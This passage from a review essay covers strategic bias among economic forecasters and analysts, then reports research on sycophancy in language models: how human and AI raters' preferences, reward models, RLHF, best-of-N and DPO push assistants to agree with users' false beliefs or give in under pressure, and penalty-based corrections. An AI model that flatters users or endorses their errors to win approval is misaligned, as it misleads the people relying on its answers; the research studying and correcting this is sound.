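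### Fitting in and standing out

A forecaster who wants to seem well informed has a reason to shade her forecast toward what people expect. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, contrast this with competitions to be the most accurate, which give forecasters a reason to shade their forecasts away from what people expect.

Suppose forecasters who correctly name next year's growth rate share a $1,000 prize. One forecaster thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that growth will be 3 per cent and a 20 per cent chance that it will be 4 per cent. She expects 60 rivals to say 3 and only 10 to say 4. If she says 3, she wins about $6.60 on average (0.4 × 1,000/61). If she says 4, she wins about $18.20 (0.2 × 1,000/11), so she names the less likely figure. This kind of contest pulls forecasts away from the prior.

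Forecasters in a contest exaggerate even when everybody understands that they do, because the prize depends directly on the number they submit. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that shading for the sake of reputation, by contrast, disappears once the market expects it, and forecasts become imprecise instead. A lack of visible shading is therefore only weak evidence against the reputational theory.

In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012) modelled forecasters who care about both their reputation and winning a contest. These forecasters shade their reports toward the prior if reputation matters more to them and exaggerate if winning does. They report what they believe only if the two motives cancel exactly. If they care enough about reputation, they can no longer convey their exact findings.

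### Thirty-three years of growth forecasts

Marinovic and colleagues estimated the balance between these motives using forecasts of American economic growth that *Business Week* collected at the end of each year. The data cover 1972 to 2004 and contain 1,318 forecasts, from about 20 forecasters in the first year and more than 60 in the last.

In the model, every forecaster starts from the same prior and has a private signal. The estimated signals are very noisy, with an error variance about 6.5 times the variance of growth, so an honest forecaster would give hers a weight of only 0.13, but the forecasters gave theirs about 0.27. If the prior was 3 per cent and a forecaster's signal was 7 per cent, her honest forecast would have been about 3.5 per cent, but she would have published about 4.1 per cent.

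The model predicts a weight of about 0.32 for forecasters who care only about the contest. The estimate is roughly seven-tenths of the way from the value for honest forecasters to that figure. The raw data support this. When one forecast was a point higher than another, growth was on average only about half a point higher. If forecasters had been shading their forecasts toward a fixed prior, growth would have differed by more than a point.

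However, the model assumes the same prior every year, while real forecasters share fresh news. The estimates imply that forecasts for any one year should have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, but the actual figure averaged 0.84. The forecasts therefore moved together from year to year much more than the model allows, and some of what the model treats as private signals was probably shared news. If that news misled all the forecasters in the same way, their forecasts could be too extreme without anyone trying to stand out.

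Shared errors also make the estimate less certain than it looks, because 1,318 forecasts of only 33 outcomes contain much less information than 1,318 independent ones. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independent data is unrealistic, but they believe the direction of the result still holds.

### Why agreement is weak evidence of herding

Forecasters read the same official statistics, so their forecasts would lie close together even if every forecaster were honest. With signals as noisy as the *Business Week* estimates, honest forecasts for a given year would have a standard deviation of only about 0.75 points, compared with 2.2 for growth itself. The main identification problem in the field data is that an observer who cannot see what each forecaster privately knew cannot tell shared information from deliberate conformity.

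The average forecast, or consensus, can also be too cautious even when every forecaster is honest. Suppose 50 forecasters share a prior of 3 per cent, and their private signals have independent errors and average 7 per cent. Each forecaster gives her signal a weight of 0.13 and the prior a weight of 0.87, so the consensus is about 3.5 per cent. Someone who could see all 50 signals would give their average a weight of 0.88 and forecast about 6.5 per cent. Averaging the forecasts cancels the errors in the signals but leaves the prior's weight at 0.87. A principal would be wrong to blame yes-men for the cautious consensus, and replacing the forecasters with equally honest ones would not help.

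A more useful test is whether forecasts tend to miss high or low. An honest analyst should be too high about as often as she is too low, whether her own news was better or worse than people expected. If analysts herded, those above the consensus would more often be too low, because they had forecast less than they believed. Marinovic and colleagues report that Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) applied this test to financial analysts and found that their forecasts were instead too far from the consensus. An unforeseen shock should not create this pattern, since it makes forecasts on both sides of the consensus miss in the same direction.

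Chen and Jiang (2005) likewise found that analysts gave too much weight to their private information. They used the consensus as a proxy for prior expectations and tested whether forecasts that departed from it had predictable errors.

Jegadeesh and Kim (2010) found signs of herding in analysts' recommendations. Share prices reacted more strongly to recommendations further from the consensus, as they would if investors thought analysts needed strong evidence to break with their colleagues. This evidence is less direct, because a bold recommendation may simply contain more news and so move prices more. The disagreement with the other two studies could also be real. An earnings forecast can soon be checked against the published figure, whereas a recommendation is harder to judge, so analysts may have more reason to conform when they recommend shares.

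### Publicity, imitation and overconfidence

Laster, Bennett and Geoum, in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, compared forecasters with similar information but different incentives, so shared information could not explain any difference in their behavior. They assumed that firms pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity that a correct forecast brings. Under that assumption, even forecasters with identical information should publish different numbers, and those whose pay depends most on publicity should be furthest from the consensus.

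Laster and colleagues tested this on 20 years of forecasts from the *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* survey. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly departed from it by a wide margin. The size of the departures varied between industries as they expected. This fits the contest theory better than the reputational one, although industries may also differ in the kind of person they hire.

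In *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased*, Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996) tested a subtler form of reputation-seeking. When a forecaster makes several forecasts of the same outcome, her clients can judge her ability from the pattern of those forecasts before the outcome is known. A less able forecaster could therefore gain by imitating the pattern of an able one, even if this made her forecasts less accurate.

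Ehrbeck and Waldmann's data contradicted the idea that forecasters imitate more able forecasters in order to look able themselves. The forecasts were biased in the directions typical of forecasters with large errors, so if anything the forecasters were imitating less accurate ones. The review by Marinovic and colleagues adds that those who changed their forecasts most also had the largest errors, so someone who wanted to look able should have avoided large changes. Ehrbeck and Waldmann concluded that their results were consistent with psychological explanations of forecast bias.

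One such explanation is overconfidence. A forecaster who overrates her private signal will give it too much weight even if she only wants to be accurate, so her forecasts will look like those of someone trying to win a contest. The *Business Week* estimates cannot distinguish overconfidence from contest incentives. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in private information explains biases in professional forecasts*, favour overconfidence. The distinction matters to a principal who wants better advice, because changing how she pays a forecaster will not necessarily correct the forecaster's overconfidence.

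Some of the biases may not be stable enough to need either explanation. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, point out that economists usually find predictable errors by fitting a regression to past forecasts. When Eva and Winkler tested these regressions on data not used for fitting, the regressions often predicted errors poorly and would not have improved the forecasts. Errors that are predictable only in hindsight are poor evidence of a deliberate strategy. Some biases did hold up, notably a persistent average error in forecasts of interest rates.

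### Young analysts and established ones

If forecasters conform because their reputations are insecure, beginners should conform most. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) and Clement and Tse (2005) found this among analysts, according to a review by Marinovic and colleagues. Other studies in the review found that analysts with better records herd less, and that herding is more common when the environment is uncertain or the outcome is further away.

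Experience changes both what an analyst knows and what she has to lose, so a veteran may depart from the consensus simply because she has better information. Accuracy can help separate these explanations. Clement and Tse found that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding forecasts, which suggests that many bold analysts did know more. But Lamont (2002) found that older and more established economic forecasters made more extreme and less accurate forecasts, which better information cannot explain. They may have been exaggerating, or success may have made them overconfident.

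Clarke and Subramanian (2006), also in the review, found that forecasters who had previously done very well or very badly were the boldest, while those with middling records stayed closer to others' forecasts. An analyst with an excellent reputation can survive a mistake, and one with a poor reputation has little to lose, so conformity may be strongest among those in between.

### Reputation as a check on an analyst's own bias

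Stock analysts may have an interest in being optimistic. Their employers can earn fees from the companies the analysts cover and commissions from clients who trade, and friendly analysts may get better access to managers. In their review, Marinovic and colleagues describe analysts' optimism as an especially well-documented form of bias. They cite Hong and Kubik (2003), who found that analysts with a record of optimism had more successful careers than equally accurate colleagues.

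Career rewards do not remove an analyst's bias if the employer profits from it, so their effect depends on who judges the analyst. Fang and Yasuda (2009) found that an analyst's personal reputation limited the effect of conflicts of interest. Hong and Kacperczyk (2010) used mergers between brokerage houses as a natural experiment and found less bias where analysts faced more competition.

These results suggest that judging experts by reputation can reduce their own bias. However, the results do not show what replaces that bias. An analyst who became less optimistic might be reporting her findings more faithfully, or she might have moved toward what the market expected. Telling these two apart requires knowing her private signal, which an experimenter can observe directly.

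### An experiment with balls inside balls

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, built a laboratory version of the reputational model. Each ball had a shell and a hidden core, each of which was either blue or orange. The expert saw the shell and had to report its colour. The core's colour stood for the truth, and the shell's colour might be a clue to it.

The ball came from one of two equally likely urns, and the expert did not know which. Shell and core always matched in the informative urn, while in the other the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. Across both urns, the shell matched the core 75 per cent of the time. This was the same rate as in the earlier example of Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, where honesty was possible up to a prior of 0.75. Meloso and colleagues therefore used one prior below this limit and one above it, with 60 per cent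 of the cores blue in some rounds and 80 per cent in others.

An evaluator read the report, saw the core and stated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The expert was paid that probability in euros, so an expert whose evaluator was certain it had come from that urn earned €1 for the round. The evaluator was paid for accuracy. The 94 participants kept the same role for 64 rounds but changed partners at random after each one.

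Before each draw, experts chose either to report the shell's colour truthfully or to say "blue", the expected colour, even if the shell was orange. Once they had experience of the game, they chose to report truthfully 49 per cent of the time when 60 per cent of the cores were blue, and 37 per cent of the time when 80 per cent were.

The difference between 49 and 37 per cent is in the direction the theory predicts and is the experiment's best evidence for a pull toward the prior. The overall level of dishonesty is harder to interpret. When 60 per cent of the cores were blue, an expert with an orange shell could expect only about two cents more from telling the truth than from lying. With so little at stake, people might have chosen almost at random, which would also have produced about 50 per cent. At the stronger prior, lying about an orange shell earned roughly ten cents more than telling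 the truth, yet more than a third of the choices were still honest.

About 41 per cent of experts misreported most of the time under both priors, 30 per cent were mostly truthful under both, and 15 per cent switched from mostly truthful to mostly false when the prior became stronger. The theory allows for both constant misreporting and switching, because even at the weaker prior an expert does best to misreport if evaluators expect him to. It does not allow for honesty at the stronger prior. Meloso and colleagues suggest that some of the consistently truthful experts disliked lying. A firm that could identify such people might gain more from hiring them than from redesigning everyone's pay.

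The misreporting would hurt a principal who had to act before seeing the core. When 80 per cent of the cores are blue, an honest report of a blue shell should raise her probability of a blue core to 92 per cent. These experts said "blue" so often regardless of the shell that their report should raise it only to 83 per cent. Overall, their reports would give her about 28 per cent of the variance reduction that honest reports would. At the weaker prior the figure is about 35 per cent, so a principal would lose most of the information even where honesty was a possible equilibrium.

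The experts in the ball experiment had no stake in any decision, yet they often hid their information when honesty was possible and slightly more profitable. By contrast, a review quoted by Meloso and colleagues found that in experiments on biased experts of the kind Crawford and Sobel modelled, the experts systematically reveal more than the theory predicts. The games also differ in whether the two parties share a goal. In the experiments on biased experts, honesty is an equilibrium when both parties want the same decision, because the truth then benefits them both. An expert who wants only to look good does not share the evaluator's goal, even if he has no bias about the subject.

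### How well evaluators saw through the experts

The table compares the evaluators' average judgments with those of an ideal evaluator who knew how often the experts misreported. Each figure is the probability, in per cent, that the ball came from the informative urn.

| Report and core | 60% of cores blue: actual | 60% of cores blue: ideal | 80% of cores blue: actual | 80% of cores blue: ideal |
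|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue", core blue | 54 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| "Blue", core orange | 35 | 40 | 30 | 44 |
| "Orange", core orange | 59 | 67 | 59 | 67 |
| "Orange", core blue | 15 | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The evaluators ranked the four cases in the right order, and most of their averages were fairly close to the ideal. The largest gaps were for reports of "orange" when the core was blue, a combination that only the uninformative urn could produce, but even there the median answer, about 1 per cent, was nearly right. More evaluators went wrong when an expert said "blue", the core was orange and 80 per cent of the cores were blue. Many experts said "blue" whatever they had seen, so this error should not have hurt the expert's reputation much, but the evaluators took it as strong evidence that he was badly informed.

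The evaluators misjudged when to trust the experts. Meloso and colleagues used the evaluators' answers to estimate how often each one believed the experts were truthful. The median rose from 50 per cent at the weaker prior to 65 per cent at the stronger one, while actual honesty fell from 49 to 37 per cent. The evaluators seem to have mistaken accuracy for honesty. When most cores are blue, an expert who always says "blue" is usually right, and evaluators who learn from experience may come to trust him more.

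A principal can make the same mistake outside the laboratory. An adviser who repeats the answer she expects will have an excellent record on questions where that answer is usually right. She cannot tell from this record whether he would have reported bad news, and she may find out only when the correct answer is one she did not expect.

In this experiment the evaluators' error weakened the incentive to conform, though lying still paid more than honesty. They punished wrong reports of "blue" heavily and were too lenient toward wrong reports of "orange", so at the stronger prior an expert with an orange shell gained only about ten cents by lying. With ideal evaluators he would have gained about 22 cents.

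Meloso and colleagues also replaced the human evaluators with a computer that treated every report as truthful, and told 47 new participants how it worked. When 60 per cent of the cores were blue, the share of truthful choices rose from 49 to about 66 per cent. The computer made honesty more profitable for an expert with an orange shell, who could expect to earn about 22 cents more by telling the truth than by lying, compared with two cents more when humans evaluated the reports. When 80 per cent of the cores were blue, the computer made no significant difference, because lying was still more profitable.

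Another 48 participants faced a computer that began with no assumption about the experts' honesty and learned from experience. They behaved much as other participants had toward people. In their first rounds at the weaker prior, they misreported 46 per cent of the time, so the computer had little basis for treating their reports as honest, and they had little reason to become more honest. An evaluator's wariness reduces the reward for telling the truth, so a history of poor advice is hard to escape even when the question is uncertain enough for honesty to be possible.

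Hörner and Onuchic describe three experiments relevant to how evaluators behave when they want a claim to be true, which tests using neutral colours cannot show. Thaler (2024) found that people thought news was more likely to come from a truthful source when it suited their politics. In Thaler (2025), the incentive to seem truthful could lead senders to tailor false reports to the receiver's political beliefs. Alysandratos and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare an expert's advice with a populist's, and many failed to identify the expert. In Hörner and Onuchic's model of two competing advisers, the evaluator must favour the less expected of two equally credible answers. The three experiments suggest that on political questions many people would favour the more expected answer instead.

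### Real careers and observable signals

The advantage of the laboratory is that an expert who sees an orange shell and says "blue" has undoubtedly misreported, and shared information cannot explain it. But his choice had little effect on his earnings. At the stronger prior, an expert who was always honest would have given up roughly €1.20 over the whole session, while the average expert earned about €36. He also met a different evaluator in each round and had no lasting reputation. Far more is at stake in a career, which could make people misreport more, or could make them more careful about lying if exposure would end the career.

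The ball experiment could not detect exaggeration either, because experts could misreport only toward the prior. Its results therefore do not conflict with the many field studies that found forecasters too far from the consensus. Those forecasters were competing for attention, and some knew a good deal about their own ability. The laboratory experts were not competing, since each was paid according to his own reputation, and they did not know their own ability because nobody knew which urn was in use.

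Anonymous surveys change the incentives of real forecasters. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* publishes individual forecasts under code numbers. If forecasters conform to protect their reputations, anonymity should spread their forecasts out, but if they exaggerate to win publicity, it should bring them closer together. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts were more dispersed in this survey than in one that published names. On its own, this would suggest that forecasters conform when they are named, contrary to the team's *Business Week* estimate, but they suggest that forecasters may instead exaggerate more in the anonymous survey. The two surveys also had different panels, which could explain the difference.

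A better test would compare the same person's named and anonymous forecasts for the same year. Even this could fail, because people in the industry told Marinovic and colleagues that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the number they already prepared for publication. Preparing a second forecast takes effort, and some may fear that the survey's editor would notice a difference. Matching numbers could therefore mean either that the published forecast was honest or that the forecaster submitted the same slanted number twice.

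## What human preference data reward, and how training amplifies it

Researchers can rarely see what a forecaster privately knew, but they can read the answers that a chatbot's raters compared and see which ones they chose. They can use these records to check whether raters reward agreement, and the mathematics of approval training to work out how far a trained system will exaggerate the raters' preferences.

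### Fifteen thousand comparisons

Sharma and colleagues made the first systematic study of such records in 2023. They drew 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user. Then they estimated, with a logistic regression, how much each feature raised the odds that a rater would prefer an answer if the other features were equal.

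On pairs it had not seen, the regression predicted 71.3 per cent of the raters' choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, but raters also favoured truthful answers. No feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about six points, so if two answers were otherwise alike, raters would choose the one that matched the user's views at most about 56 per cent of the time.

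To assess "matching", GPT-4 picked the answer that agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". That could be an answer that gives a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe or one that repeats a user's false belief. The regression therefore shows that raters like answers that suit the user, but not how often they like answers that agree with the user's errors.

A second experiment tested responses to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. The comparison favoured the endorsement, which was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the correction came without an explanation. Against a correction that explained the error, the endorsement usually lost, but it still won 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions, meaning those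 Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also preferred the truth less reliably when the misconception was hard. Because difficulty was defined by Claude 2's own ratings, some of the reward model's mistakes may reflect gaps in knowledge rather than a bias towards agreement.

Optimising answers against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the model was used to pick the best of up to 32 answers, users' mistakes and wrong suggestions influenced the chosen answers less. Their influence fell further when Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthfulness to the conversation it scored. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, by contrast, the assistant became more likely to repeat users' mistakes, and its feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked the text. Some sycophancy was present before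 reinforcement learning began, so this stage cannot be its only cause.

### Agreement with users who are right

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with mistaken ones in three datasets. These were hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena (votes from users of a public website) and Community Alignment (choices among four answers by people in five countries). An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 cases, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92 per cent of the time.

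The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more validating than the other, minus the percentage in which it was less so.

| Users' claims | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
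| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

These results confirm that raters tend to favour agreement, though ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. Much of the agreement they favour is with users who are right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where the preference for validation was strongest on moral claims that the grader judged invalid. There, the preference also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points when little depended on the claim to 16.3 when a lot did, whereas in hh-rlhf it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

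Even if people prefer agreement only when the user is right, a reward model trained on their preferences may learn to reward agreement in general, including when the user is wrong. This could happen if most users in the data are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train models on the data to test it.

### How training exaggerates a small preference

Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when approval training makes a system agree more often with a false belief. Suppose a user states such a belief and the starting model agrees with it 30 per cent of the time. Raters shown one agreeing and one correcting answer choose the agreeing one 62 per cent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing answer's score is higher by the logarithm of its odds of being chosen, ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5.

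For simplicity, suppose every agreeing answer has a score r of 0.5 and every correcting answer a score of 0. Training at strength β multiplies each answer's relative probability by exp(βr), which is about 2.7 for agreeing answers at β = 2 and 1 for correcting answers. The odds of agreement therefore rise from 30:70 to about 82:70, so the system agrees 54 per cent of the time after training, up from 30 per cent.

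| Agreement before training | After training at β = 1 | At β = 2 | At β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% | 13% |
| 30% | 41% | 54% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% |

A system that starts out evenly divided and trains at β = 1 ends up agreeing 62 per cent of the time, exactly as often as raters prefer agreement. Stronger training makes it agree more often than that. A system that almost never agreed at the start is fairly well protected against raters who like agreement. It changes much less, because training in this idealised form only reweights answers that the starting model might already give.

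The general result does not require all agreeing answers to have the same score. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / E[exp(βr)],

where the covariance and the average are both over the starting model's answers. In the example this is 0.36/1.52, or 24 percentage points. Agreement rises if and only if the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(βr) than correcting ones.

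When β is small, the average scores of the two groups determine whether agreement rises or falls. When β is large, a few very high scores can matter more than the averages. Suppose that 5 per cent of the correcting answers are good enough to score 2, while the rest still score 0 and the agreeing answers 0.5. Agreement rises from 30 to 35 per cent at β = 1, but falls to 24 per cent at β = 2 and to 2 per cent at β = 4. A few exceptionally flattering answers could have the opposite effect, making agreement fall at first and then rise. A test after light training may therefore mislead a developer about whether heavier training will raise or lower agreement.

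Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule, except that only the ranking of the scores matters. If 30 per cent of answers agree and every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, the best of four answers is a correction only when all four are, which happens 24 per cent of the time. Agreement therefore rises to 76 per cent, whether the gap in scores is 0.5 or 0.01. The effect is smaller in practice because real scores overlap.

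### From raters' choices to scores

In the ideal case, the gap in average scores between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer matter here, because choices between two answers of the same kind don't show which kind raters prefer.

Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when the average gap is not positive. Suppose one agreeing answer in ten is so crude that it wins only 1 per cent of its comparisons with corrections, while the others win 62 per cent. Raters then choose the agreeing answer 56 per cent of the time, but the crude answers pull the average log-odds just below zero. Extremely weak training would reduce agreement very slightly. At β = 2, however, training would raise it from 30 to 51 per cent, because it would almost eliminate the crude answers and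 make the other agreeing answers more common. When the quality of answers varies widely, the average gap therefore poorly predicts the effect of strong training.

The equality also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices correctly, which it cannot do if, for example, they prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues show that the scores will still favour agreement if the raters' preference for it is large enough compared with the model's errors. If all the relevant choice probabilities, real and fitted, lie between 20 and 80 per cent, a preference of 62 per cent is large enough when the model's average error is below about eight percentage points.

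### The smallest correction

The remedy they derive is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is

λ = max{0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)},

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ the average among its correcting ones. In the example λ is 0.5, the same as the gap in scores, and it returns agreement to 30 per cent. Training can still improve the answers within each group, for instance by making corrections clearer. Of all the ways to stop agreement from rising, this one changes the trained system's answers least, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

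The penalty prevents training from adding to the problem but leaves the original 30 per cent in place. It must also apply only where the user is wrong, because it would otherwise cancel improvements. For example, if the user is right, the starting model agrees 70 per cent of the time and the gap in scores is again 0.5, then ordinary training at β = 2 would raise correct agreement to 86 per cent, and the same penalty would prevent that gain.

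A developer therefore needs to know which beliefs are false, but a developer who always knew this could reward the truth directly. Training prompts with deliberate errors solve part of this problem, and a single penalty for agreeing with any of the errors is simpler than a separate penalty for each. Papadatos and Freedman (2024, cited in Shapira et al.) used such a penalty to reduce sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. If the detector misses subtle endorsement, such as a one-sided choice of facts, training may teach the system to agree subtly.

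### What public reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistake to factual questions. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged an answer the assistant had already given. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

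Corrections scored higher on most prompts, but agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent. This fits the earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters and reward models usually, but not reliably, score truthful answers higher. The three reward models gave similar results despite their different sizes.

Because of this mixture, an overall average can hide the harm. Suppose agreement has a score advantage of 0.5 on 35 per cent of prompts and an equal disadvantage on the rest, and the starting model agrees 30 per cent of the time on both groups. At β = 2, agreement rises to 54 per cent on the first group and falls to 14 per cent on the second. The overall rate drops from 30 to 28 per cent, and a developer who looked only at that figure would conclude that training had helped.

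As N increased in best-of-N sampling, agreement rose on prompts where the reward model favoured it and fell on the others, as the measured gaps predicted. Some connection was expected, because the same reward model was used to measure the gaps and select the answers. But the answers came from a different language model, which suggests that the gaps were not specific to one model's wording. In a separate comparison, a model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

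These measurements are limited evidence about commercial assistants, because developers often use larger, private reward models and real users do not always announce their mistakes in a set phrase. One of the prompts asks the assistant for its favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not an error. The two instructions may also have produced different styles of answer, so some of the gap could come from reward models scoring encouraging or confident prose more highly. The theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. Most importantly, the experiment began with finished reward models, so it did not test whether the raters' choices had caused the gaps.

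### Rating the answer to one's own question

Raters might favour agreement out of politeness, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because the answer matches their own beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second motive makes the bias worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they hold any misconception the prompt expresses.

In an invented example, raters who share the misconception choose the agreeing answer 80 per cent of the time, and other raters choose it 30 per cent of the time. If users rate the answers to their own prompts, training at β = 2 raises agreement from 30 to 87 per cent. If strangers rate them instead and one in five shares the misconception, the agreeing answer wins 40 per cent of comparisons, and training lowers agreement to 16 per cent. Using strangers helps much less when the misconception is common. If four in five of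 them share it, training still raises agreement to 70 per cent.

A direct test would have the people who wrote the prompts and independent raters judge the same pairs of answers, but none of these studies ran one. The existing datasets offer only indirect evidence. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced hh-rlhf, reports that crowdworkers wrote the messages themselves and then chose between two replies. It also reports that Anthropic told them "lying isn't helpful", which may have offset some of the bias. Voters on Chatbot Arena likewise judge answers to their own questions. Yet on invalid moral claims, the preference for validation was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and only 3.4 in hh-rlhf, so whether raters wrote the prompts cannot be the only factor. The instructions, topics and people also differed.

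The crowdworkers who judged responses to the 266 misconceptions for Sharma and colleagues had not written the prompts, but they still chose some of the persuasive responses that endorsed a misconception. Good arguments could have misled them even if they had no wish to see their own beliefs confirmed. Having people rate responses to prompts they did not write may reduce the bias, but raters would still need the time and the means to check facts.

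### Replacing the human raters

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback from explicit rules or other AI models, which might avoid human raters' biases. But AI raters can have a similar bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the open model Gemma judged answers according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a written statement of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

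Grading instructions can also introduce a bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on guides that promoted the value and, separately, on guides that promoted its opposite.

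The first group of trained models became more prone to unwarranted agreement than the second, and the difference grew with training, as the theory would suggest. It was 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps, 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. By the end, the first group was more prone to it for all 20 values. However, the researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random gave differences in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant scoring guide can teach a model to agree, but it doesn't show that most such guides do.

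### Sycophancy from data that do not reward agreement

A developer who checks that the preferred answers in the training data are no more agreeable than the rejected ones may still end up with a sycophantic model. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that this check would have failed for OLMo 3, an openly documented model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

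When a user objected to the model's correct answers to multiple-choice questions, the model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time before direct preference optimization (DPO) and 32 per cent afterwards. Yet the preferred answers in the training data agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9 per cent compared with 6.4). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred in just 10.6 per cent of cases.

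The cause seems to have been which models wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when a user objected. Blank and colleagues trained a model on these pairs alone, and it gave in 35 per cent of the time. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent. Training apparently made the model more like the large model and less like the small one, even in a habit that the examples rarely showed.

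This is consistent with the formula for how training changes agreement, because DPO also gives each answer an implicit score, and giving in evidently had a high one. But it violates the assumption used to link scores to comparisons, which is that each prompt has its own scores, fitted to choices between agreeing and correcting answers to that prompt. The OLMo data contained almost no conversations in which a user disputed a fact, so the scores for such conversations must have come from what the system learned elsewhere.

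AI models wrote these answers and no human raters compared them, so the experiment does not rule out that human raters also contribute to sycophancy. It does mean that unbiased raters would not be enough to prevent it. Blank and colleagues also filtered out up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible, but the model gave in about as often as before. Training on pairs drawn from a wide pool of models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, raised sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full dataset, probably because the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers differed less in how readily they gave in.

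## Experiments that train, test and correct language models

Blank and colleagues found the likely cause of OLMo 3's sycophancy only by retraining the model, because its training data looked harmless. Other researchers have also changed a model's training or instructions and measured the result. Some wanted to know where sycophancy comes from, but most wanted to remove it, and their corrections often had side effects.

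### Early findings and a current model

In early tests, a user mentioned his politics before asking a question. According to *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Perez and colleagues (2022) found that language models tended to give the answer the user preferred and that RLHF could make this worse. Wei and colleagues later found more of this behaviour in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

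Wen and colleagues (2024) described a related failure, in which training on human approval raised approval without making the answers more correct. This can happen even when the evaluator had no prior opinion for the model to agree with, because an evaluator who can't check an answer may reward whatever sounds convincing.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran some of the 2022 tests on a recent model, GPT-5.4-mini. On one test, the model's answer matched the user's stated view 71.7 per cent of the time. This fell to 54.8 per cent when they told the model in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to put accuracy before agreement, and rose to 89.5 per cent when they told it to agree and validate.

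They also had a simulated user repeatedly challenge the model's answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy under this pressure was 59.6 per cent with no special instructions, 81.9 per cent with the accuracy prompt and 8.7 per cent with the agreeable prompt. The model could evidently resist pressure much better than it did by default. But users found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying, so a developer who relied on their ratings would have a reason to drop the accuracy prompt.

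### How much of an update is sycophantic

To separate sycophancy from reasonable updating, Atwell and colleagues measured how much further a model moves toward an opinion when the user expresses it than when a third party does. The models judged how an unfinished conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a given country would accept it.

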